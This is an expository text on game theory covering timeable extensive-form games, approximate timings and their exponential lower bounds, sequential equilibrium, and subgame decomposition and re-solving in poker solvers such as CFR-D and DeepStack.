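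The program handles each edge of the tree once to build the graph and each arrow once to delete it, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. With C for the coin toss, the three games give these results:

| Game | Arrows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin game | C→1, C→2, 1→2, 2→1 | Cycle between 1 and 2 |
| Player 1 moves only on heads | C→1, C→2, 1→2 | Times 0, 1 and 2 |
| Second player moves only if the first guessed right | C→1, C→2, 1→2, 2→1 | Cycle between 1 and 2 |

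Kuhn poker has 13 points, one for the deal and one for each of the twelve information sets. The 24 edges that lead to decision nodes become 21 arrows, because the six deals lead to only three opening information sets. The procedure finds no cycle and assigns each point a time equal to its depth in the tree.

When the program finds a cycle, one can break it by giving a player on the cycle more information. If player 1 alone learns the result of the toss in the coin game, her information set splits into an early one and a late one. The early set can then have time 1, player 2's set time 2, and the late set time 3. This changes the game, though, because player 1 now wins every time.

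### Randomizing the schedule

The organizer might try to hide the order by choosing the times at random. For a player to learn nothing from the times observed so far, those times must have the same probability distribution at every node of an information set.

No random schedule can achieve this in a game without an exact timing. Jakobsen and colleagues prove it by replacing each node's random time with its average. The time rises by at least one along every edge in every draw, so the average does too. All nodes in an information set have identically distributed times, so they have the same average. The averages are therefore an exact timing. In the coin game, player 1's average time would have to be both at least one lower and at least one higher than player 2's, which is impossible.

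This argument assumes that the averages are finite. If some are not, we can average t/(1 + t) instead, which lies between 0 and 1. These averages still rise along every edge and agree within each information set, and in a finite tree we can scale them up until they rise by at least one along every edge. A random schedule can therefore at best keep the leak small.

### Two meanings of "timeable"

Carminati and colleagues use *timeable* in a narrower sense, for games in which the nodes in each information set all lie at the same depth of the tree. This is the equal-count rule of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Kovařík and colleagues call such games *1-timeable*, because each move can take exactly one unit of time.

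Every 1-timeable game is timeable, since the depth of a node can serve as its time. The converse is false. Selten's horse violates the equal-count rule, so it is not 1-timeable, but it is timeable because Ann, Bob and Chloe can move at times 0, 1 and 2. The version of the coin game in which player 1 moves only on heads is also timeable but not 1-timeable.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that adding pauses turns any finite timeable game into a 1-timeable one. A pause is a chance node with only one possible move.

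1. List the distinct times of an exact timing in increasing order, and replace each time by its position 0, 1, 2 and so on. A parent and its child have different times, so the positions still rise by at least one along every edge. They also still agree within each information set. There are at most n distinct times, so the last position is at most n − 1.
2. On the edge from each node h to each child h′, insert t(h′) − t(h) − 1 pauses.
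3. Every edge of the new tree takes exactly one unit of time, so the depth of each original node equals its time. Nodes in the same information set therefore lie at the same depth.

The pauses affect neither the players' information nor their choices and payoffs, so the two games are strategically equivalent, and perfect recall survives if the original game had it. The original tree has n − 1 edges, and each needs at most n − 2 pauses. The new tree therefore has at most

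n + (n − 1)(n − 2) ≤ n²

nodes.

Selten's horse needs one pause, but some games need a number of pauses that grows with the square of their size, as Kovařík and colleagues show with an example. In one simple game of this kind, player 1 has N chances to stop. If she stops, player 2 chooses between two actions without knowing when she stopped. If she never stops, the game ends. Player 2's information set has to come after player 1's last chance, so if she stops at her k-th chance, player 2 has to wait for at least N − k pauses. The whole tree needs N(N − 1)/2 pauses. With N = 100, it has 401 nodes and needs 4,950 pauses.

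Results about games with equal depths therefore apply to all finite timeable games after padding, although the padded tree can be much larger.

### How timeability relates to perfect recall

Neither perfect recall nor timeability implies the other. The coin game has perfect recall but isn't timeable. The game with Alice's door lacks perfect recall but is timeable, since she leaves the house at time 0 and decides at time 1 whether to go back.

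Timeability rules out absentmindedness. If a path passed through an information set twice, the second node would need a later time than the first, but nodes in the same information set must have the same time. In the merged graph for the absentminded driver, an arrow leads from his information set back to itself, because he goes from one exit to the other and both are in that set.

With only one player, perfect recall does imply timeability. Along any path, the number of entries in the player's sequence never falls, and it rises by one whenever she moves. With perfect recall, this count is the same at all nodes of an information set, so each point in the merged graph has a single count. A cycle has to return to its starting count, so it can't pass through any of the player's information sets and would have to consist entirely of chance nodes. But merging leaves chance nodes unchanged, and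 a tree contains no cycles.

The same argument shows that, in a multiplayer game with perfect recall, every cycle passes through information sets of at least two players. Each player's information sets are in order, but different players' orders can conflict.

The one-player result fails if perfect recall is weakened to A-loss recall. Suppose a volunteer chooses whether to fill in questionnaire A or B first, then does both, but forgets the order. While she fills in A, she doesn't know whether she has already done B, and vice versa. She has A-loss recall because her uncertainty comes from forgetting her own choice. But her information set for A comes before the one for B if she starts with A, and after it if she starts with B, so the game isn't timeable.

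| Tree | Perfect recall | Timeable | Equal depth in every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selten's horse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coin game | Yes | No | No |
| Alice's door | No | Yes | Yes |
| Questionnaires in a forgotten order | No | No | No |
| Absentminded driver | No | No | No |

Giving players more information by splitting an information set can destroy perfect recall, but it cannot destroy an exact timing. The same times still work, because splitting the set only means that fewer nodes have to share a time. Perfect recall fails, for example, if a poker player who never looks at her card is allowed to see it for her opening move only, because she has forgotten it by the time she faces a bet.

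### Chronological order and sequential equilibrium

The economist Jörgen Weibull had defined exact timings in his 2009 lecture notes, as Jakobsen and colleagues acknowledge. He called information sets with such a timing *chronologically ordered* and argued that such games are the natural domain of *sequential equilibrium*, a widely used refinement of Nash equilibrium.

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced sequential equilibrium to deal with decisions that players never face if everyone follows the equilibrium. Every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, even at information sets that play never reaches. To judge what is optimal, a player needs a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each node in her information set. If equilibrium play reaches the set with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines the belief. If it doesn't, one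 changes the strategies slightly so that every action has positive probability, calculates the beliefs, and lets the changes shrink to zero. The limits of such beliefs are called *consistent*.

Kreps and Wilson claimed that a player can always explain a consistent belief by a single conjecture about which strategies her opponents used instead of their equilibrium ones. Kreps and Ramey disproved this with an example in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987). They also found that even when such a conjecture exists, it can contradict the assumption that everyone will follow the equilibrium from then on.

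A game from Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, illustrates the contradiction. A fair coin decides whether three players move in the order 1-2-3 or 3-2-1, and none of them learns which. In equilibrium, whichever of players 1 and 3 moves first ends the game immediately, so player 2 never gets a turn. If he did get one, he could bet on either order or make a safe choice. A correct bet pays him 3, a wrong one pays nothing, and the safe choice pays 2 if the others follow their equilibrium strategies. Let p be the probability he assigns to the order 1-2-3. The safe choice is best only if

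2 ≥ 3p and 2 ≥ 3(1 − p), which means 1/3 ≤ p ≤ 2/3.

Such a belief is consistent. If players 1 and 3 are equally likely to let the game continue by mistake, then p = 1/2 however rare their mistakes are. But to explain this belief, player 2 has to suppose that both players sometimes depart from their equilibrium strategies. If the order is 1-2-3 and he makes the safe choice, player 3 moves next. She is in the same information set as if she had moved first, so his explanation implies that she may depart from her strategy now. Yet player 2 is supposed to choose his action assuming that she won't.

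This can happen only because player 3's information set comes both before and after player 2's. With an exact timing, any departure that led to player 2's turn happened at an information set with an earlier time, and all the remaining moves belong to sets with later times. Player 2 can therefore revise his view of what happened before without changing his expectations about what comes next. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, this is why Weibull restricted attention to chronologically ordered games.

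The restriction doesn't resolve the other problem that Kreps and Ramey found, because even in a timeable game, there may be no single set of strategies that produces a consistent belief. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and both choose A in equilibrium. Player 3 moves only if at least one of them chose B, but doesn't learn who did. If the first two players make equally rare, independent mistakes, then in the limit player 3 believes that exactly one of them chose B and that each is equally likely to have done so. No pair of independent strategies produces this belief, because if each player sometimes chooses B, both sometimes do. The game still has an exact timing, because players 1, 2 and 3 can move at times 0, 1 and 2.

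Kreps and Ramey show that both problems disappear if a player can average over several conjectures. The opponents' strategies are then correlated in her mind, even though the opponents choose independently. Kreps and Ramey warn that if we accept this correlation, other kinds of correlation that sequential equilibrium excludes may seem just as reasonable.

Others changed the solution concept instead of restricting the games. Weibull (1992), in *On Self–Enforcement in Extensive–Form Games*, required each player's strategy to be at least locally optimal at each of her information sets under some hypothesis about how everyone behaves. The hypothesis must agree at least approximately with the proposed strategies wherever her information set gives no evidence of a departure from them.

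Milchtaich accepts only explanations with no unnecessary departures. In his three-player game, a single departure is enough to explain why player 2 has a turn. Either player 1 let the game continue, so p = 1, or player 3 did, so p = 0. In both cases the right bet yields 3, more than the safe choice, so the equilibrium fails Milchtaich's test. The drawback is that some games have no equilibrium that passes the test, whereas every finite game with perfect recall, timeable or not, has a sequential equilibrium.

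## Approximate timing and how long it takes

A game with no exact timing may still have a schedule that reveals very little to the players. In the coin game, where each player guesses whether she moved first, the organizer can hide the order fairly well by starting at a random time. With N time slots, the organizer draws i uniformly from 1 to N − 1, then lets one player guess at time i and the other at time i + 1. A player who moves at time 1 knows that she is first, and one who moves at time N knows that she is second. At any other time, she learns nothing from the clock, because a player who moves then is equally likely to be first or second.

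### Measuring the leak

A random schedule, or *timing*, is a probability distribution over labellings of the tree in which times rise by at least one along every edge. A player's *timing information* at a node is the list of times of her own moves on the path to that node, including the current one. To compare this information at two nodes, Jakobsen and colleagues use the *total variation distance* between two random quantities X and Y:

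δ(X, Y) = Σ max(Pr(X = x) − Pr(Y = x), 0), summed over all values x.

The distance is 0 if X and Y have the same distribution and 1 if they have no possible values in common. A timing is an *ε-timing* if the distance is at most ε for any two nodes in the same information set.

In the coin game with N = 101, the first mover's time is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, and the second mover's any number from 2 to 101. Only time 1 is more likely for the first mover than for the second, so the sum has one nonzero term and the leak is 1/100.

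A player is equally likely to be first or second, so she moves at time 1 with probability 1/2 · 1/100 = 1/200, and at time 101 with the same probability. In these two cases, which together make up 1% of games, she is certain to guess right instead of being right half the time. Watching the clock therefore raises her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.505.

The same relation holds in general. In *A numbers-on-foreheads game*, Jakobsen (2015) considers a gambler who receives a draw from either X or Y, each with probability 1/2, and has to guess which. His best strategy is to name the distribution under which the value he sees is more likely, and it succeeds with probability 1/2 + δ/2.

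No schedule with fewer than 101 slots gets the leak in the coin game down to 0.01. Suppose two random times lie in an interval of length L and their averages differ by at least 1. Let δ be the probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It moves a distance of at most L, so the averages differ by at most δL, and hence δ ≥ 1/L. In the coin game, at least one player moves on average at least one unit later when she is second than when she is first. Times from 1 to 101 span 100 units, so the leak is at least 1/100 with 101 slots and larger than 1/100 with fewer.

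### What a player can gain

Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that a player moves only once. She can do nearly as well without a clock as with one. She picks a node in her information set, randomly draws a time as if she were at that node, and acts as she would have acted at that time. The distributions of the drawn time and the real time are at most ε apart, so her expected payoff falls by at most ε. This strategy ignores the real clock, so she can also use it in the original game. Having a clock therefore improves her expected payoff by at most ε.

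Jakobsen and colleagues extend this to games with perfect recall in which a player moves at most m times, and state that she gains at most mε. Their proof replaces real times with invented ones at all of her last moves, then at all the moves before those, and so on, allowing a loss of ε for each of the m rounds. But the loss in a round can exceed ε if the player used an earlier time to decide where to go next.

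A small game shows that the bound fails in general. A coin lands out of sight. The player picks a number from 1 to 100 and then guesses the coin, winning 1 if she is right. The organizer draws a secret number x from 1 to 100 and asks for the pick at time x. He asks for the guess at time 102, or at time 103 if the coin landed tails and the player picked x. For any given pick, the timing differs between heads and tails only if x equals that pick, so this is a 0.01-timing. With m = 2, the player should gain at most 0.02. But she can read x off the clock and pick it, and the time of her guess then reveals the coin. She always wins instead of winning half the time, so she gains 0.5.

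A weaker bound does hold. Start at the player's last information sets and work backward, against opponents who ignore the clock. At each set she invents times for one fixed node, redrawing until she gets times at which her old strategy would have taken the actions she remembers taking. She then acts as that strategy prescribes. This costs at most ε multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponents make the moves leading to that set. Adding up the costs gives two results:

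- The gain is never more than ε times the number of the player's information sets.
- The gain is at most mε if her own choices don't affect which information set she comes to next, except by ending her part in the game. For her j-th move, the probabilities then add up to at most 1.

When the opponents play an equilibrium of the original game, they ignore the clock. If a player deviates by using the clock, she could imitate that deviation without it and lose no more than the bound. The imitation gains her nothing in equilibrium, so using the clock gains her at most the bound. The equilibrium is therefore still an approximate equilibrium of the timed game. The correction changes how small ε must be, but for any given game the organizer can still make the possible gain as small as she likes if she has enough time.

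Where the bound mε applies, a player can come close to it. In an example from Jakobsen and colleagues, chance draws a number from 1 to k in each of m rounds. The player may guess it, which ends the game and pays 1 if she is right. Or she may pass, in which case she learns the number and goes on to the next round, though she has to guess in the last one. Without a clock she wins with probability 1/k. Now suppose that her turn comes late with probability ε in each round, and that the delay equals the number drawn. She can pass until she notices a delay and then guess its length. She wins with probability

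1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − ε)ᵐ/k.

With ten rounds, a hundred numbers and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.105 instead of 0.01. Her gain of 0.095 is just below mε = 0.1.

### Why approximate timings exist

Jakobsen and colleagues show how to construct an ε-timing for every ε > 0. The construction needs perfect recall, because a player can count their moves from the list of times at which they moved. The absentminded driver's list has one entry at the first exit and two at the second, so he can tell the exits apart under any schedule. It is unclear whether an approximate version of perfect recall could be defined in a similar way.

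The organizer needs random times X₁ < X₂ < … < Xₙ such that any two selections of the same size have almost the same joint distribution. The organizer schedules the root at time 0 and every move d steps below it at time X_d. With perfect recall, a player has made the same number of moves at every node of an information set, so the player sees the same number of times at each node and learns almost nothing from them beyond that number.

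Jakobsen turns the search for such times into a game between gamblers and a dealer, who sticks a different number on each gambler's forehead. The gamblers see everybody's number except their own and bet on how theirs ranks. The dealer can never make these bets exactly fair, but she can make her expected loss as small as she likes by using large enough numbers.

For two moves, the schedule from the coin game is sufficient. With three moves, the distance between two times can give away which move is missing, so the organizer has to randomize the scale of the gaps. She draws an exponent K, each value in some range being equally likely, and sets

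X₂ = X₁ + 2ᴷ and X₃ = X₁ + 2ᴷ⁺¹.

Suppose a player sees two times that are 8 apart. They could be X₁ and X₂ with K = 3, X₂ and X₃ with K = 3, or X₁ and X₃ with K = 2. All three are equally likely, so she can't tell whether the missing move came before, between or after hers. She can learn something only from the smallest and largest possible gaps. To make these rare, the organizer needs on the order of 1/ε different exponents, so some gaps must be at least about 2^(1/ε). X₁ must range over an even longer interval so that she can't learn anything from how large the times are.

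For more moves, the construction is recursive. Given suitable times X₁, …, Xₙ, the organizer uses them as exponents to generate n + 1 new times Y₁, …, Yₙ₊₁. She draws Y₁ from a very long range and each gap Yᵢ₊₁ − Yᵢ from the numbers between 1 and 2^(Xᵢ), up to a constant factor.

If a player doesn't see Yᵢ₊₁, the gaps on either side of it merge into one. The later gap is usually drawn from a much larger range, so adding the earlier one hardly changes its distribution. For example, if a number is drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, adding a random number from 1 to 10 changes its distribution by a distance of only 0.0055. The player's view is therefore almost the same as if the exponent Xᵢ had been missing from the list, and the original times were chosen to hide which exponent is missing.

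Every additional move puts the previous times into an exponent. For n moves, the times grow as a *tower* 2^(2^(…)) with n − 2 twos and a multiple of 1/ε on top. Jakobsen proves that any choice of times with this property must grow at least this fast. For a leak of 0.005, two moves need times up to 201, three need at least 10⁶⁰, and four need at least 10²²⁵. Jakobsen compares the last figure with the age of the universe, which is about 10⁶¹ Planck times (units of about 5 · 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds).

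### An order that takes exponential time

These times hide every possible selection of moves, but much less may need to be hidden in a particular game. Jakobsen and colleagues therefore looked for games that no method can time quickly.

In one example, chance assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to three players, who never learn their numbers. The holders of the numbers then move in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2. The players have no real choices and could just press a button that does nothing at each turn. But the information sets still require that no player can work out her number from the times of her two turns.

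Let t₁, …, t₆ be the six times. We can assume that they don't depend on who holds which number. If they did, the organizer could pick one assignment at random and use its times for all of them without increasing the leak. The waits between the two turns are then

- A = t₆ − t₁ for the holder of number 2,
- B = t₃ − t₂ for the holder of number 3,
- C = t₅ − t₄ for the holder of number 1.

The proof compares the logarithms of these waits, to base 2.

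1. The waits B and C both fall within A and don't overlap, so A ≥ B + C.
2. It follows that log A ≥ 1 + log((B + C)/2). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log A ≥ 1 + (log B + log C)/2.
3. On average over the random schedule, log A therefore exceeds log B or log C by at least 1.
4. In an ε-timing, the pairs of times that the players see differ in distribution by at most ε. So do the logarithms of the waits, because a calculation based on the times can't distinguish two cases better than the times themselves.
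5. By the same argument about averages as in the coin game, the logarithms must span an interval of length at least 1/ε. No wait is shorter than 1, so no logarithm is negative. Some wait must therefore have a logarithm of at least 1/ε.

The schedule thus needs at least 2 to the power 1/ε time units. Jakobsen and colleagues prove the weaker bound of 2 to the power 1/(2ε) because they let each turn be up to a tenth of a unit away from its place in the order, which they need to do for longer games. The difference in step 3 may then be only 1/2.

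For ε = 0.01, the weaker bound is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ time units. At one unit per second, that is about 36 million years. Without the freedom to stray, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ units. The coin game needs only 101 slots for the same leak, because each player observes a single time and has no waits to compare.

### Towers of exponentials

A player who sees one time can use only its size as a clue. If she sees two, she can also use the distance between them, and with three she can compare the ratio of two distances. Hiding each further kind of clue can add another exponential to the time needed.

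Jakobsen and colleagues prove that for every r there is a game with 16r + 3 players, each moving at most 3r times, in which every ε-timing with small enough ε takes time at least a tower of r twos with 1/ε on top. For r = 2, this means 35 players with up to six moves each and a time of at least 2^(2^(1/ε)). Even for r = 1, the proof covers only ε below 1/360, and this threshold shrinks quickly as r grows.

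The proof starts from an order like 233112 and adds one exponential at a time:

1. Take an order that already needs a tower with r − 1 twos. Give each of its players an extra turn near the beginning and another near the end.
2. Add 16 new players, whose turns are interleaved with the others in groups of four. If their times hardly reveal which number they hold, the gaps between successive stages of the game must, with high probability, either grow rapidly all the way through or shrink rapidly all the way through.
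3. The original players can tell from their own times which of these has happened. If the gaps grow, let each player measure how long after her first turn each later turn comes, and take logarithms. The distances at least double from stage to stage, so their logarithms rise by at least one.
4. These logarithms are therefore an approximate timing of the shorter order, with a somewhat larger leak. They must reach the height of the old tower, so the actual times must reach 2 to that power. If the gaps shrink, the same argument works with distances measured back from each player's last turn.

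Step 4 may leave the turns slightly out of place, so the bound for the shorter order has to allow for this.

### Unreliable clocks

The results so far assume that everybody knows the exact time. Jakobsen and colleagues also consider an organizer who can make a wait of length t feel to the players like any length between t/c and ct, for some constant c. The players need not know when the game began.

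The coin game is easy to run under these rules because each player moves only once. She therefore has no wait to measure, and the organizer can make every turn seem to come at the same time.

A modest distortion is also enough for the order 233112. If the organizer schedules one turn per time unit, the holder of number 2 waits five units between her turns and the others wait one. With c = √5, about 2.24, the organizer can make every wait feel like √5 units, so the players learn nothing from their waits.

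But no fixed c is enough for all games. For every c and r, there is a game with 16(2c⁴ + r) + 11 players that still needs a tower of r twos with 1/ε on top when ε is small. For c = 2 and r = 1, the game has 539 players. The organizer can exactly time every finite game with perfect recall only if the possible distortion grows without limit as waits get longer. She then makes the wait between any two successive turns of a player feel the same, so the player's clock only counts that player's turns.

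In relativity's *twin paradox*, a twin who travels fast into space and back ages less than the one who stays home. Jakobsen and colleagues remark that an organizer could distort players' clocks this way to time games that otherwise have no exact timing, provided that the players can't feel acceleration. They leave open whether it would work on players with perfect accelerometers.

### Timing leaks in protocols

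A computer that receives a request over a network also learns when the request arrived. In *Preventing Active Timing Attacks in Low-Latency Anonymous Communication*, Feigenbaum, Johnson and Syverson (2010) report that simple timing attacks break *onion routing*, which sends encrypted messages through a chain of relays to hide who is talking to whom. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2016) say in *Timeability in Extensive-Form Games*, the conference version of the work on timeability, that it has consequences for onion routing. The 2018 version lists security protocols only as a possible application and leaves open whether its techniques can help design them.

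If each participant receives only one request, as in the coin game, random delays on the order of 1/ε can be enough to keep participants from learning their place in a sequence. With two requests each, the necessary delay can already be exponential in 1/ε, so it is worth a designer's time to check first whether an exact timing exists.

An ε-timing also protects only against participants who don't share their times. In the coin game, two players who compare their times know who went first, however many slots there are. Such delays therefore give limited protection to a network in which one attacker may watch several relays.

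The lower bounds come from games built to be difficult, with many players and carefully interleaved turns, so they don't show that a typical game without an exact timing needs a long approximate timing. Jakobsen and colleagues ask whether natural families of games have reasonable bounds.

Results on a closely related problem suggest that how long approximate timing takes depends on what the players are trying to find out. In *Online Ordinal Problems*, Gravin, Sun and Tang (2022) study tasks in which a player sees numbers but only their order affects her payoff. They ask how large the numbers must be before their sizes stop helping her. In one task, she sees all but one of the n numbers on a die and guesses how the hidden one ranks, and the numbers have to grow like a tower of exponentials. In the *game of googol*, she turns over n slips of paper one at a time and tries to stop at the largest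 number, and numbers on the order of (n/ε)ⁿ are enough to keep her advantage from seeing their sizes below ε.

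## Public states and subgame solving

Linear programs and plain CFR work on the whole game at once. A chess program can instead analyze the current position and ignore positions that can no longer arise. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, describe how much memory this saves. If we cut a game with S positions halfway down, each piece has about √S positions, and a solver needs to store only one lower piece at a time. Researchers had solved checkers, with 5 · 10²⁰ positions, by 2007. Two-player limit hold'em has fewer positions but was still unsolved in 2013, because nobody knew how to divide a game with hidden cards without losing all guarantees.

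In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack, and player 1 checks. The subtree below this node contains only half of player 2's information set, because player 2 can't tell whether player 1 has the queen or the king. If we add the node where player 1 has the king, we also need the one where player 1 has the king and player 2 has the queen, because player 1 can't tell those two apart. Continuing this way brings in all six deals, so the smallest piece we can separate is everything that follows a check, with six starting nodes.

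Even this larger piece depends on the rest of the game, because player 2's best reply to a bet depends on how player 1 would have played each card she might hold. Suppose player 1 always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three and never bets the queen. If player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 1 has the jack with probability 1/4. Calling then earns him 1/4 · 2 − 3/4 · 2 = −1, the same as folding. If she bet every card, calling would earn him 0, so he should always call.

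### Public states and ranges

Information is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Kovařík and colleagues call information *public* if everybody receives it in a way that makes it obvious that everybody did, for example when a dealer turns a card face up. Public information is always common knowledge, but players can sometimes deduce common knowledge that nobody announced. Finding all the common knowledge in a game can take a lot of work, so solvers usually divide the game by its public information only.

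A *public state* is the set of histories with the same publicly observed events. Kuhn poker has five public states before the hand ends: the start, the completed deal, a check, a bet, and a check followed by a bet. All except the start contain six histories. Every information set lies inside one public state, because each player observes every public event. The *subgame* below a public state consists of its histories and all their descendants, so no information set crosses its boundary.

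A player's *range* at a public state is a probability distribution over her private situations there, based on her own past choices. With the strategy above, player 1's range after a bet is 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king. After a check it is 2/5 for the jack and 3/5 for the queen. Player 2 hasn't acted yet, so his range gives each card 1/3. Together, the ranges determine how likely each history h in the public state is:

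Pr(h) is proportional to p(h) · r₁(h) · r₂(h).

Here p(h) is the probability of the dealer's choices, which is zero for deals that give both players the same card, and r₁(h) and r₂(h) are the range entries for the players' private situations at h. We can now treat the subgame as a separate game in which chance draws a starting history with these probabilities, each player learns her private situation, and play continues as before.

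### Solving the top without storing the bottom

Burch and colleagues used this idea in *CFR-D*, a version of CFR that stores only the top of the game, the *trunk*. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the ranges at every public state just below the trunk from the current trunk strategies.
2. Solve each subgame for its ranges.
3. Calculate the counterfactual value of each player's information states at the entrance of each subgame, and pass these values back to the trunk.
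4. Discard the subgame solutions and update the trunk strategies by regret matching.

Let the trunk of Kuhn poker consist of the deal and player 1's opening move. In the first iteration she bets each card with probability 1/2, so all ranges are uniform. In the subgame after a bet, player 2 folds the jack and calls with the queen and king. In the subgame after a check, both follow the equilibrium in which she always checks. The trunk receives these values for player 1:

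| Her card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Regret for betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Queen | −1/6 | −1/9 | −1/36 |
| King | 1/2 | 7/18 | +1/18 |

In the second iteration she therefore bets only the king, and player 2, facing that range, folds the queen too. If he still calls with the king, betting the jack is now worth (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6, while checking it is still worth −1/3. Her total regret for betting the jack rises from −1/6 to 0. The trunk needs to store only how much player 2's replies are worth to her, not the replies themselves.

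Burch and colleagues prove that a player's regret after T iterations is at most

Δ · n · √(kT) + T · N · ε,

where n is the number of information sets in the trunk, k the largest number of actions at any of them, Δ the range of payoffs, N the number of information sets at the subgame entrances, and ε the error of the subgame solutions. Burch and colleagues estimated that CFR-D could solve limit hold'em with less than 16 gigabytes of memory, although a complete strategy would fill more than 200 terabytes. It pays for this with time, because it solves every subgame again in each iteration. If it uses CFR for the subgames, halving the error takes about 16 times as much work instead of four times, and Burch and colleagues considered the time for limit hold'em still too long.

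### Re-solving a subgame during play

CFR-D leaves the player without a strategy for the subgames, so she has to solve each one again when she reaches it, and the ranges alone aren't enough to do that.

For example, in a sequential version of rock-paper-scissors, player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing her choice. In equilibrium, her range assigns probability 1/3 to each option. Every reply earns player 2 the same against this range, so a solver might return a strategy that always plays rock. Player 1 could then switch to paper and always win.

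Burch and colleagues prevent this by storing the opponent's counterfactual values at the entrance of the subgame. In equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0 to player 1. If player 2 always plays rock, they are worth 0, 1 and −1, and the increase for paper shows that player 2's strategy is a mistake. At the entrance of their re-solving game, the opponent can either take the stored value and stop, or play on. The solver must find a strategy under which playing on never gives her more than the stored value.

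They prove that such a strategy, combined with the old trunk strategy, is no more *exploitable* than the original, meaning a perfect opponent can't win more against it. The proof works backward from the entrances. No entrance is worth more to the opponent than before, and nothing else in the trunk has changed, so none of her earlier actions can be worth more either.

In tests of the method on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and 936 information sets, the loss from re-solving approached zero as the number of iterations grew. With an earlier method that ignored the stored values, the strategy remained exploitable for about 0.08 chips per hand.

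*Student of Games* (2021) describes *continual re-solving*, in which a program applies this method at every decision. The program needs only its own range and its opponent's counterfactual values from the previous step. According to Schmid's *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), DeepStack combined continual re-solving with neural networks that estimate values below a depth limit. DeepStack was the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em.

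### What each condition contributes

With perfect recall, a player's information states form a tree. Each later information state in a subgame follows from exactly one of the information states in which she can enter it, so she can choose her best play separately for each entry state and assign that state a value.

This fails for the poker player who forgets her card after checking. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, checking the jack is worth −1/3 if she folds to a bet, and checking the king is worth 7/18 if she calls. But she faces both bets in the same information set. If she always calls, the jack's value falls to −1/2, and if she always folds, the king's falls to 2/9. A trunk that used both −1/3 and 7/18 would rely on values she can't obtain together.

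Timeability helps with players who are waiting. A subgame has to start with an information state for everybody, not just for the player about to act. In the proof of one of their theorems, Kovařík and colleagues show how to add the missing states for each player:

- At her own turn, her state is her information set.
- Immediately after her turn, it is that information set and the action she took.
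- At later nodes where she waits, it also includes the number of moves since then. Before her first turn, she counts from the root.

A waiting player thus learns only how many moves have passed. If all nodes of her next information set lie at the same depth, this count is the same at each of them, so she can remember it without learning anything new. If the depths differ, she has to forget the count when her turn comes. In a finite timeable game, adding pauses can make the depths equal.

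To get public states, one starts with all players' sets and merges any two that overlap until none do. In the padded tree, each public state lies at a single depth, so a solver that stops at a given depth never splits one.

### Why the coin game can't be divided

In the coin game, C is the toss that decides who guesses first. Players 1 and 2 move first at nodes A₁ and A₂, respectively, and second at nodes B₁ and B₂. Each B node has two copies, one for each possible earlier guess. Player 1's information set contains A₁ and both copies of B₁.

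If player 2 goes first, player 1 has to wait at A₂. Suppose she has a separate information state there, "waiting". At B₁, she has then been through the start, "waiting" and her turn, but at A₁ only the start and her turn. The game requires that she cannot tell A₁ from B₁, so she must forget that she waited.

The only way to avoid this is to give her no new information state at A₂. Her state there can't be the one in which she guesses, because she knows whether it is her turn, so it must be the one she started in, which then contains both C and its descendant A₂.

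The same reasoning for player 2 puts C and A₁ in one state. A public state must contain every information state that overlaps it, so C, A₁ and A₂ share a public state. Player 1's information set adds both copies of B₁, and player 2's adds both copies of B₂. All seven nodes where somebody moves are in one public state, so there is no subgame to cut off.

Letting the players forget that they waited doesn't help either. Player 1's turns then form one public state and player 2's another, but each contains descendants of nodes in the other. A subgame that starts from either state includes everything except the toss.

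Sets that contain a node and its descendant also occur in more ordinary games. *Problems with the EFG formalism* (Kovarik and Lisy, 2019) mentions phantom versions of board games, in which a player may try an illegal move, hear privately that it isn't allowed, and try again. The waiting opponent can't tell how many attempts there have been, so her information set can contain both a node and its parent. If the rules limit the number of attempts, these sets can be removed by adding pauses that make every turn the same length, which doesn't work in the coin game.

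### Games described by their observations

Kovařík and colleagues would record what waiting players know as the game proceeds, instead of reconstructing it afterward. In their *factored-observation stochastic games*, one or more players act in each state of the world, and the world then moves to a new state, possibly at random. After every step, each player receives a private observation and everybody receives a public one. A player's information state is the list of her observations and actions, and a public state corresponds to a list of public observations.

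Two theorems connect these games to trees:

1. Every factored-observation game can be unrolled into a tree with information sets for all players at all nodes. This tree has perfect recall, and none of its public states contains a node and its descendant. Conversely, every tree with these properties comes from some factored-observation game.
2. Erasing what players know while they wait leaves an ordinary extensive-form game with perfect recall in which each information set lies at a single depth. Conversely, every such extensive-form game comes from some factored-observation game.

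With pauses, the second theorem covers all finite timeable games with perfect recall. Every player observes something after every step, even if only that a step has occurred, so the players share a common clock. We can use the number of public states on the path to a node as its time. All nodes in an information set follow the same number of observations, so they get the same time.

Kovařík and colleagues note that games without an exact timing would fit their framework if players could miss some steps, but they doubt that allowing this would be worth the complications.

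### Public information that the tree doesn't record

The second theorem guarantees that a suitable factored-observation game exists, but there may be several. In an example from Kovarik and Lisy, a referee draws card A or B and shows it. Player 1 has one second to bet or give up, and then player 2 has one second to do the same. All bets go to player 1 if the card is A and to player 2 if it is B.

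If player 2 watches from the beginning, the card is public as soon as the referee shows it, and a solver can treat A and B as separate subgames. If he must keep his eyes closed until his turn, both cards belong to the same public state while player 1 decides. Both cases have the same ordinary tree, with perfect recall and equal depths. Kovarik and Lisy also found trees with no single most informative way to fill in what waiting players know, so a rule to reveal as much as possible wouldn't always give a unique answer.

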